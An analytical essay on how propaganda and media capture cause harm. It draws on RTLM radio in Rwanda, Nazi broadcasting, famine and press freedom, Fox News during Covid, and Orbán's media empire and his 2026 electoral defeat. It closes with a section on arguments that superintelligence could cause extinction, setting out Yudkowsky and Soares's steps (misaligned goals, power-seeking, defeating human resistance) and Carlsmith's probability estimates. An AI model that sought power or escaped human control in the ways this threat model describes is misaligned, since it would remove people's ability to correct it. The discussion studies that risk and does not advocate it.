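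*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to test whether hateful radio broadcasts caused mass killing. The station RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Hills can block a radio signal, so Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to estimate how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station. He then compared villages in the same district, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter and for the height and ruggedness of their own land. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills that happened to stand between a village and a transmitter, which should have nothing to do with how willing the villagers were to kill.

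He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts prosecuted after the genocide. Full radio coverage of a village raised that number by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. The national effect was much smaller, because the average village had reception in only about a fifth of its area. More people also joined militias when villages within 10 kilometres of theirs had RTLM reception, probably because some listeners went out and recruited others.

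| People prosecuted | Number | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia members and organisers | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Other civilians | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

The table counts perpetrators, not deaths. If deaths rose in proportion to participation, RTLM caused roughly 50,000 to 100,000 deaths. But militias probably did most of the killing, and if they did all of it, the militia figure of 29 per cent would imply 145,000 to 290,000 deaths. Either range could be too high, since some of the extra killers may have murdered people others would have killed anyway. However, Yanagizawa-Drott found in a later household survey that women in villages with reception had lost more of their children, especially sons, so some of the added participation probably did lead to more deaths.

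He also checked the state station, Radio Rwanda, which carried much less incitement. Its reception had no detectable effect on violence, so a radio signal alone was not enough to increase it.

### How much can the Rwandan estimate bear?

The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts that radio drove the genocide. He surveyed 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered his question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. The timing also casts doubt on radio's role, because most of the killing happened in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. However, the record includes only four dated transcripts from April.

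Straus still thinks RTLM had a marginal effect, by coordinating local leaders and making it clear who held power. This is compatible with an effect of 10 per cent. A man recruited by a militia leader could truthfully say that the radio had not persuaded him, even if it had persuaded the leader. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a blog post about an early version of the radio study, adds that no estimate of RTLM's effect could refute Straus's main claim that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence around them. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) reprints Straus's argument with the same conclusion.

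*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) disputes the estimate itself. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, points out that reception is not the same as listening, since Rwandans also listened in bars, at work and at the houses of neighbours who had radios. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict which of two villages had more perpetrators. The full statistical model picked the right village 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent when radio reception was left out. He also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared districts.

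Random errors in measuring who was listening would usually make the effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain why the study found one. The original method also depends on differences between neighbouring villages, and comparing whole districts discards them. The prediction test is more worrying, but a real cause of a tenth of participation could still add little to a forecast. The 10 per cent figure is a careful estimate, but it comes from one set of court records and could be substantially wrong.

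RTLM was private only in name: hardliners close to the ruling party founded it, and after the president's assassination on 6 April it spoke for the new government. It could credibly tell Hutus that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis, because the army and the militias were on its side. An ordinary media owner could not credibly promise that. Straus names three other conditions that made the genocide possible: a civil war, a state able to mobilise people in every village, and a long history of classifying Rwandans by ethnicity.

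### German radio under two governments

German radio worked first against the Nazis and then for them. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with strong and weak signals as control of the broadcasts changed. Until 1929 German radio carried almost no politics. The government then introduced pro-government political news and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler controlled the stations after he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

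In the September 1930 election the Nazis won about 18 per cent of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio they would have won 22 per cent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41 per cent without radio. Hitler's nationalist coalition partners took another 8 per cent, so radio may have given the coalition its majority. But Hitler was already chancellor, and his government had suspended civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders, so falling short of a majority might not have stopped him.

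Nazi radio propaganda later increased the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942. Most of these deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The propaganda also led people to send more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. These effects were strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and her co-authors measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters. If the propaganda had only convinced people that they could get away with persecution, it should not have reduced persecution anywhere, so some listeners must have been reacting to the message itself.

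The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, most of whom lived in Poland, the Soviet Union and other countries outside Germany. The killers there did not depend on denunciations by German radio listeners, so propaganda's effect on its audience in Germany can directly explain only a small part of the Holocaust. Propaganda may have mattered more by strengthening the regime, but nobody knows how many deaths would have been avoided without it.

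### Hugenberg's press empire

Alfred Hugenberg is a better test of what a private owner can do. He bought a publishing house in 1916, while still running the finances of the arms maker Krupp, and later added a news agency, many newspapers and Germany's leading film company, Ufa. He once called the press a "channel to the brains of the people". In 1928 he became leader of the German National People's Party, which wanted an authoritarian government.

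Hugenberg's newspapers did not bring his party many votes. Its share fell from 14 per cent in 1928 to 7 per cent in 1930, while the Nazis rose from 2.6 to 18.3 per cent, though their press was small and badly produced. Hung, in *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, quotes a Social Democratic editor who counted Hugenberg's publishing house among the losers of the 1930 election, along with the big liberal publishers Mosse and Ullstein. The liberal papers had attacked Hitler for years, and many of their readers apparently voted for him anyway. Hung concludes that the audience was much harder to lead than the publishers had believed.

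The press did have some political influence, though. *Political power of the press in the Weimar Republic* (Nguyen, 2022) used the growth of Berlin's railways to study the effects of newspapers reaching more people. It found that partisan papers raised their parties' vote shares and that wider circulation increased polarisation. Hugenberg's papers may have slowed his party's decline without stopping it.

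Hugenberg did more for Hitler as a politician than as a publisher. In 1929 he campaigned alongside the Nazis for a referendum against Germany's war reparations, which gave them a respectable ally. The campaign also led the government to start political broadcasting on the radio, which Hitler took over in 1933. According to Ryback's *The Oligarchs Who Came to Regret Supporting Hitler*, Hugenberg supplied the "electoral capital" that made Hitler's appointment as chancellor possible. Hugenberg joined the cabinet expecting to control Hitler, but was out within five months and gradually had to surrender his media companies to the Nazis. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that by mid-1941 Nazi publishers accounted for more than 80 per cent of the newspapers in circulation.

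Fascist leaders also had friends among press owners elsewhere. The Jewish Independent's *Bad news for the Jews* describes the historian Kathryn Olmsted's work on six British and American owners whose papers reached about 65 million readers a day and regularly paid fascist leaders to write for them. Neither country became a dictatorship. Germany did, but it had also suffered a lost war, mass unemployment and a president who ruled by decree. A press owner seems able to destroy a democracy only if it is already failing, and there is no credible way to estimate what share of the resulting deaths the owner caused.

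### Famine and the missing news

People can suppress a warning without hating the victims, and the deaths can be far more numerous. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers alert a government to starvation that its own officials may be afraid to report. They also inform the public, which gives a government that faces elections and an active opposition a strong reason to send food.

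China's Great Leap Forward is Sen's main example. From 1958 the Communist government forced peasants into communes and moved many of them from farming to projects such as steelmaking. Local officials competed to report record harvests, no newspaper could contradict them, and the state collected grain as though the harvests were real. At the height of the famine, Sen writes, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

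Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), put the deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. They found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, but that areas that grew more food per person had higher death rates. The state had set its quotas by expected harvests, took the most from productive areas, and could not adjust when the crops fell short. This supports Sen's view that bad information killed people, but it also shows that the death toll depended heavily on the quotas.

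China's leaders did have some information about the famine. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a purge that made other officials even more afraid to speak. The worst year of the famine followed. A newspaper report alone might have achieved no more than Peng's letter. The second half of Sen's argument, about the political damage to a government that lets people starve, applies only where reporters can inform voters and voters can remove the government.

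Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, in a province with many newspapers. For months the authorities played down the famine and most papers kept quiet. Then in August *The Statesman*, a British-owned paper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the dying and attacked the government's failure. Sen credits the paper with forcing a serious relief effort, but it came too late for most of the victims, who could not vote out the government in London.

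Sudan had an elected parliament in 1988, when a famine in the south killed perhaps 250,000 people. The victims lived in rebel territory during a civil war, so politicians in Khartoum lost few votes by letting them starve. Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan was not a functioning democracy, but Sen's rule predicts less each time they exclude a country this way. Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that although India has avoided major famines since independence, its ordinary death rate was for decades so much higher than China's that the extra deaths equaled the toll of the Great Leap famine about every eight years. A free press is good at reporting sudden disasters but much worse at keeping attention on chronic hunger.

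*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) gives firmer evidence for a smaller claim. It compared Indian states over more than three decades and found that when crops failed or floods came, states where more people read newspapers, especially in local languages, distributed more food and spent more on relief.

Nobody knows how many people a free press would have saved in China under the same government. If it had prevented only a tenth of the deaths, it would have saved between 1.65 and 4.5 million people, well above the number of deaths RTLM could plausibly have caused. But the one-party state that controlled the press also owned the grain, ran the communes and punished people who left to look for food. A private owner would have none of those other powers, and would usually have rivals with every reason to report a food shortage that the owner hid.

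### Fox News in the pandemic

The closest thing to a suppressed warning under private ownership is American cable coverage of Covid-19. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity were two of the most popular hosts on Fox News, which the Murdoch family controls. Carlson warned his viewers in early February 2020 that the virus was dangerous, while Hannity played it down until well into March. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Yanagizawa-Drott and two colleagues compared counties where people watched more of Carlson with counties where they watched more of Hannity.

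Hannity's viewers said they had changed their behaviour later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's said they had done so earlier. Counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths. A typical difference in relative viewing was associated with about 30 per cent more cases in mid-March and over 20 per cent more deaths two weeks later. These counties might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used sunset times, which affect how many people are at home watching television when each programme is on, and the result held. The gap in cases began to close after Hannity changed his tone.

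The United States had recorded only about 2,000 Covid deaths by 28 March, so the extra deaths implied by those percentages up to that date probably numbered in the hundreds. The study also compares two programmes on the same channel. Murdoch did not make both hosts take the same position, so the study measures the harm done by a careless broadcaster more than the harm of concentrated ownership.

*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020), by Andrey Simonov and colleagues, used channel numbers to estimate the effect of the channel as a whole, much as Martin and Yurukoglu had done for voting. It found that a 10 per cent increase in Fox viewing made people 1.3 percentage points less likely to stay at home. *Cable News and COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* (2022), by Matteo Pinna and colleagues, used the same method and found that Fox reduced vaccinations in May and June 2021.

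Fox's effect on vaccination could have caused many more deaths than Hannity's few weeks of reassurance. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. If Fox was responsible for a tenth of the refusals behind those deaths (an invented figure), it caused about 23,000 deaths. That would be terrible for one broadcaster, but far below a million. It also required a deadly virus, an audience that already distrusted public health officials, and politicians who were giving the same message.

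### Making other dangers worse

Control of information could also be a risk factor, making a catastrophe with another cause more likely or reducing people's ability to respond to it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways this could contribute to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI.

In one of their causal chains, Americans come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that China is about to overtake them in AI. Their government may then cut corners on safety, fund autonomous weapons and cooperate less with Beijing, and each of these steps could make a war or an AI accident more likely. A government that controls the press could start such a scare deliberately, and private media owners competing for viewers could start one unintentionally.

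Covid is an example of a weakened response. In late December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and a few days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that introducing control measures one week earlier would have reduced cases in China by 66 per cent by the end of February, and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent. Officials might have hesitated even with an open press, as many in Europe did after being told about the virus, so the estimate measures the effect of delay rather than of censorship.

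Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't give a number of deaths for any of these routes. Each step in their hypothesis is plausible, but the probability that all the steps occur can still be very low.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe with one overwhelming cause, such as a superintelligence that seizes control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that interact and wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. In her example, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations weaken governments over many years. A large cyberattack on power grids might then lead to unrest and war that those governments could not contain.

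Kasirzadeh's distinction corrects the common assumption that slow harms cannot be existential. But anyone who argues for an accumulative catastrophe has to explain why the damage would become permanent and happen everywhere. Societies under strain adapt, and if one country collapses, others can help or take over. Kasirzadeh describes how such a catastrophe could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

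Even an irreversible collapse might not kill everyone. Propaganda and censorship have no physical means of killing every human being, so they could lead to extinction only through something that does, such as an engineered pathogen or a misaligned superintelligence. Information control could plausibly contribute, for instance by hiding a laboratory leak or a failed safety test.

The historical cases had limits that a worldwide system of control might lack. People beyond the reach of the propaganda stopped the killing in two of them, when Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government that RTLM served and when foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state. China's own leaders retreated from the Great Leap once they could no longer ignore the scale of the famine. If one government or alliance controlled information everywhere, there would be no outsiders to intervene.

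## How long does power built on captured media last?

Foreign armies removed the government behind Nazi radio, and rebels removed the one behind Rwanda's RTLM. Viktor Orbán, whose allies controlled most of Hungary's media, left office in 2026 after losing an election. The ranking of the two risks depends heavily on whether other countries can escape the same way, because people can recover from a bad government if they get another chance to replace it, but not from extinction.

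### What the ruler has to hide

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, class Orbán's Hungary, Putin's Russia, Chávez's Venezuela and Fujimori's Peru as informational autocracies. They find that dictators have become less violent. Of those who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 per cent ran governments that killed more than ten people a year for political reasons, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s.

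In their theory, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and most people cannot observe which. They judge from their own living standards, state propaganda, and what they hear from an informed elite that can see how the government really performs. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. An incompetent ruler therefore has to hide his failings by censoring the elite or buying its silence. He also has to hide the censorship, since people who noticed it would wonder what he was covering up.

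In the formal model in Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), the ruler pays for propaganda, censorship and bribes with money that would otherwise have raised living standards. A recession leaves him with more failure to explain and less money to spend on explaining it. An earlier version, their *How Modern Dictators Survive*, shows that incompetent rulers can survive as long as economic shocks are not too large.

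A hypothetical example shows how an excuse can slow the public's loss of confidence in a ruler. Suppose people think there is an even chance that their ruler is competent, and expect a bad year one time in five under a competent ruler and three times in five under an incompetent one. After one bad year they should put the chance that he is competent at 25 per cent, and after three in a row at about 4 per cent. Now suppose propaganda persuades them that foreign enemies are doing so much damage that even a competent ruler would have a bad year three times in five, and an incompetent one four times in five. Three bad years then lower the figure only to about 30 per cent. Confidence still falls, and the excuse stops working if people no longer believe in the foreign enemies.

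Guriev and Treisman tested parts of the theory on Gallup surveys from more than 120 countries. University-educated people approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies. Where the press was least free, less educated people were up to almost 8 percentage points more likely to believe that it had a lot of freedom. This gap is real but not huge, so many people without degrees must also have noticed the censorship.

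The theory implies that these governments are vulnerable to bad times, though an exposed ruler may not leave if he still has a police force.

### How Orbán's allies acquired the Hungarian media

Orbán returned to power in 2010, and his nationalist party, Fidesz, soon filled all nine seats on the council that regulated broadcasting. According to the Euromedia Ownership Monitor, his governments steered broadcasting licences and state advertising to businessmen with informal ties to the ruling parties. The government was the country's largest advertiser, and a study cited in *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán's defeat* (Spike, 2026) found that up to 90 per cent of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz outlets. Independent outlets ran short of money, and many closed or were sold to friends of the government. In October 2016 the biggest political daily, Népszabadság,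 shut down suddenly after an investor with ties to Orbán bought its parent company.

Two years later Orbán's allies gathered nearly 500 outlets, including every regional newspaper, into one foundation known as KESMA. The Hungarian Competition Authority did not examine the deal because the government had declared it a matter of national strategic importance. The buying continued until shortly before the election, and in October 2025 a pro-government group bought Blikk, the leading tabloid. Átlátszó's *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz’s Media Empire Is Shrinking* reports that the money for that purchase came from a bank owned by Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village who had become the richest man in Hungary.

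By one widely quoted estimate, Fidesz and its allies ended up with about 80 per cent of the media market. Mérték Media Monitor's *Fidesz-friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019) explains that the estimate is based on sales revenue rather than audience attention because Hungary has no public database of audiences. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by election monitors, gives a figure of over 80 per cent, but only for traditional media. A voter who got all her news from YouTube could therefore have avoided most pro-government media.

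Some independent outlets also survived, including the German-owned channel RTL, news sites such as Telex and 444, and the YouTube channel Partizán. In 2025 the government introduced a bill that would have let it fine and ban organisations with foreign funding. It later suspended the bill, and Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026) reports that the bill helped bring independent media record donations.

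### The election of 12 April 2026

Orbán's challenger, Péter Magyar, was a Fidesz insider until 2024, when he broke with the party and took over a tiny centre-right one called Tisza. From February to December 2025, opposition politicians got less than 5 per cent of the airtime on state television's main news bulletin. Magyar still won easily. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, gives the official results:

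| | Tisza | Fidesz and its ally |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the list vote | 53.2% | 38.6% |
| Constituencies won, out of 106 | 96 | 10 |
| Total seats, out of 199 | 141 | 52 |

Turnout was a record 79.56 per cent, and Orbán conceded the same night. Tisza had eight more seats than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

Orbán's election law enlarged his defeat. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that some rural constituencies had only 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, so whoever won the countryside received a large bonus in seats. Orbán had designed the system to favor himself, and a challenger who was popular only in the cities might have won more votes than Fidesz and still lost.

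Orbán's media empire began to weaken within weeks of his election defeat. TV2, the most popular channel, fired its news director and dropped its main news programme. The news site Index removed its editor after admitting that a "Tisza tax plan" it had published was not Tisza's, according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). In June the publisher Mediaworks, the core of KESMA, closed the tabloid Bors and turned the daily Magyar Nemzet and most of its eighteen county newspapers into weeklies. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026), said the empire had "collapsed". That slightly overstates the damage, since Átlátszó puts the job losses in this round at nearly 200, about a tenth of the Mediaworks staff.

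These outlets had depended on state advertising, which disappeared almost overnight. Even with that income, Mediaworks had lost about €40 million the previous year. Gábor Polyák, a media scholar who now heads the media authority, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* that only about half a dozen right-wing outlets could break even in a competitive market. Orbán's media and his hold on office thus depended on each other. This limits the lesson for other countries, because voters can cut off a publisher's state advertising by changing the government, but that would not remove the income of Rupert Murdoch's or Mark Zuckerberg's companies, which make their own profits.

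### Why did the propaganda stop working?

**The economy.** Most Hungarian voters had seen their living standards fall since autumn 2022, and from 2023 the country had the highest inflation in the European Union, according to Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026). Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték Media Monitor, has studied Orbán's media for years. She now thinks that she and her colleagues may have overestimated the media's influence, as she told Teczár (2026) in the interview *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*. One of her reasons is that forecasts based on economic data did well.

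Péter Krekó, the director of the think tank Political Capital, disagreed with her in the same interview, saying that in 2022 more than half of voters believed the opposition would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine. In Social Europe (2026), he adds that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that Fidesz had successfully blamed them on Brussels, migrants and the financier George Soros in three earlier elections. But the slump after 2022 was worse than what came before, so those victories do not show that propaganda could have offset its effect on voters.

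**Voters could check some false claims themselves.** Fidesz again told voters that the choice was between war and peace. In 2025, 46 per cent of Hungarians saw an immediate threat of war. A year later only 29 per cent did, and Political Capital found that 62 per cent rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to drag Hungary into the fighting. In 2022 the invasion was only weeks old and nobody could know how far it would spread. By 2026, people could see that Hungary was still at peace and that their shopping cost more. They could not check a forged tax plan in the same way, and had to rely on journalists or on Tisza's denials. Among government supporters, 78 per cent still accepted the claim about war.

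Before Péter Magyar emerged as a credible challenger, even many dissatisfied voters thought another Orbán victory was inevitable. In June 2025, 53 per cent of people polled thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44 per cent for Orbán, and more expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes villages where people kept their faces blank when politics came up, because the local party boss controlled jobs. Magyar's rallies showed them how many of their neighbours felt the same way.

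Ésik also argues that Orbán kept his base and lost because so many new people voted. The results only partly support him. Fidesz's list vote fell by about a fifth, from 3.06 million in 2022 to just over 2.4 million. Tisza won almost 3.4 million, roughly 1.4 million more than the opposition alliance of 2022. Even if every vote Fidesz lost went to Tisza, about half of Tisza's gain must have come from people who had not voted in 2022 or had supported smaller parties. Urbán suspects that the propaganda itself drove some of them, especially the young, to the polls.

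**Social media and direct campaigning.** For two years Magyar toured the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. Fidesz posted two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms, but Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. These figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of whether the posts changed people's minds.

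Google and Meta also stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025. Until then, Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87 per cent of spending on such advertising in Hungary. Urbán says the ban's importance is hard to overestimate. If she is right, two American companies used their own control of information to weaken a government's, and they could reverse that decision.

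**Leaders can be misled by their own propaganda.** Pollsters close to the government kept finding large Fidesz leads, and much of the party seems to have believed them. "We deceived ourselves", one Fidesz politician said afterwards. China's leaders made a far deadlier mistake of this kind when they believed false harvest reports. In Hungary, self-deception can explain why Fidesz kept repeating a message that had stopped working, but not why voters were unhappy.

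One election is not enough to separate these causes, and the people weighing them have their own leanings. Political Capital specialises in disinformation, and Krekó admits that as a social psychologist he is wary of economic explanations. The theory suggests that the economy did most to discredit Orbán, because falling living standards are the one signal a ruler cannot censor. But an unpopular government can survive if nobody looks able to replace it, and Magyar's campaign made him look able to. Social media and the advertising ban made it easier for him to reach people, though most of the evidence for their effect concerns attention, not votes.

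### Sixteen years is a long time

Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and held it for 16 years. During that time his government slowed European sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine, and the 2026 election cannot undo the consequences. Even if information control can be reversed, its risk includes the harm it does before then.

Some of the damage remains. Only 17 per cent of Hungarians trust the news, the lowest share in the 48 markets that the Reuters Institute surveys. The old parliament chose seven members of the National Election Commission whose terms run until 2031, unless somebody changes the law or removes them. After the election, Népszava, a newspaper that was critical of Orbán but depended on his government's advertising, lost its print edition when a company owned by Mediaworks cancelled its printing contract.

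Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) warns that voters have rejected Orbán but not necessarily his way of governing. He lost office once before, in 2002, and came back stronger in 2010. Fidesz still has more than two million voters and is well established in local government.

Magyar's party now has the same power over the constitution that Orbán had. It took state news off the air for a time and replaced much of its management. It has also given the opposition half of the nominations to the media council and limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which suggests that it does not mean to copy Orbán. But Spike reports complaints that the government withholds cabinet agendas and that Magyar singles out journalists whose coverage he dislikes. It is too early to say whether Hungary has restored a free press or only changed which party could capture it.

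### When the ruler turns to force

In Russia, by contrast, the state tightened its hold on national television after Gazprom took over NTV in 2001. For years Putin relied more on friendly owners and economic pressure than on prisons. In December 2011 tens of thousands of people in Moscow protested against a parliamentary election they believed the authorities had rigged. Putin still won the presidential election three months later.

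Putin then relied increasingly on force. Police arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January 2021, and he died in an Arctic prison in 2024. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, parliament introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army. The authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram, and most of the remaining independent newsrooms closed or moved abroad. Putin has been president or prime minister since 1999.

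Control of television does not necessarily lead to repression. Italian voters voted Silvio Berlusconi out in 2006 despite his hold on both commercial and state television, and he left office. Control of television probably helped Putin by keeping his rivals weak while he gained command of the courts and the security services.

Repression may also make a ruler less willing to leave. Guriev and Treisman studied leaders of non-democracies who left office between 1946 and 2013 after at least five years. Among those who had held political prisoners, 46 per cent were in exile, in prison or dead within a year, compared with 17 per cent of those who had held none. They do not claim that holding prisoners caused the difference, but a ruler who knows this record has a strong reason not to risk a fair election.

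### The American midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, although several of the biggest media owners had been trying to please a Republican president. This is weak evidence that such owners cannot control elections, because Skydance had owned CNN for only four weeks and had kept the network's chief executive. Ownership can take years to have its full effect, as the growth of Fox News's influence between 2000 and 2008 suggests.

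The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, and nobody knows how large the Democrats' victory would have been if the media had had different owners. But the result shows that American voters can still remove a congressional majority. Elections held after several years of Skydance ownership will be a better test of how much CNN and CBS can influence voters.

### What makes a reversal possible

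Hungary and Russia differ in many ways, including wealth, history and EU membership. Venezuela is a useful third case because its voters also seem to have rejected their government. In July 2024 the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations that showed its candidate far ahead of Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner, the police arrested about two thousand people, and Maduro began another term in January 2025.

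| | Hungary, 2026 | Venezuela, 2024 | Russia since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | Transparent | Official result contradicted the tally sheets | Not credible |
| Independent outlets | Several, with readers' support | Few, under heavy pressure | Mostly in exile |
| Coercion | Spying, smears and threats of prosecution | Mass arrests | Long prison terms, exile and deaths |
| What happened to the ruler | Conceded that night | Took another term | Still in power |

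Orbán's and Maduro's elections ended differently because Hungary's votes were counted honestly. Fidesz appointees dominated Hungary's National Election Commission, but members chosen by rival parties sat in many polling stations, and observers found the counting transparent. Hispán thinks the speed of the preliminary results also helped people accept them. A ruler who has captured the media and most institutions may still be unable to falsify an election if thousands of ordinary people see the ballots.

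Independent outlets help voters learn why they might want a change. Shortly before the Hungarian election, a former police captain gave the investigative site Direkt36 a 90-minute interview about how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza. Outlets like this received donations from readers, so the government could not silence them by withholding advertising. As in Peru, a few outlets the ruler had not bought were enough to get a damaging story out.

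Coercion is the most important of the three conditions because it can destroy both of these protections. Orbán used some coercion. His government filed an espionage complaint against the journalist Szabolcs Panyi, who left for Poland, and prosecutors wanted to charge Magyar with throwing a man's phone into the Danube. But Magyar was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. Membership of the European Union probably gave Orbán more to lose from harsher methods, and neither Putin nor Maduro faced a similar constraint.

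Even a ruler without such constraints needs police officers to make arrests, soldiers to face crowds and clerks to falsify results, and any of them may refuse. He would be much harder to remove if AI could do their work.

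## How strong is the case that superintelligence could cause extinction?

Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán at the fourth attempt. People who fear superintelligence argue that nobody would get a second attempt at controlling it, because a system that had escaped control could stop anyone from correcting the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The argument has five steps:

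1. AI will come to exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Training will not reliably give it the goals its makers intend.
3. Whatever goals it ends up with, more power will usually help it achieve them.
4. A sufficiently capable system could defeat human resistance.
5. People would then die out, because keeping them alive would not serve its goals.

Yudkowsky is nearly certain of the conclusion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used similar steps but reached a much lower probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He estimated how likely each step was to hold by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones did.

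| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
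| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The chance that all six conditions hold is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. If the two conditions Carlsmith put at 40 per cent were each 80 per cent likely, it would be about 20 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky distrusts this method. A person can split almost any event into many steps, give each a reasonable-sounding probability and end up with a low overall probability. Six steps at 80 per cent each multiply to only 26 per cent. To avoid this, a forecaster has to consider at each step what the earlier steps would have revealed. For example, if AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that people were bad at controlling it, so the next estimate should be higher.

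### How near is AI that exceeds people?

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) gives their reasons for expecting superintelligence: companies are trying to build it and stand to profit, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics limits the highest intelligence to brains. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when it will arrive. Critics such as O'Sullivan and El Louadi reply that superintelligence is remote or hypothetical, a view that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

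METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

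The individual figures are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that when METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours early in the year, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean doubled ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another.

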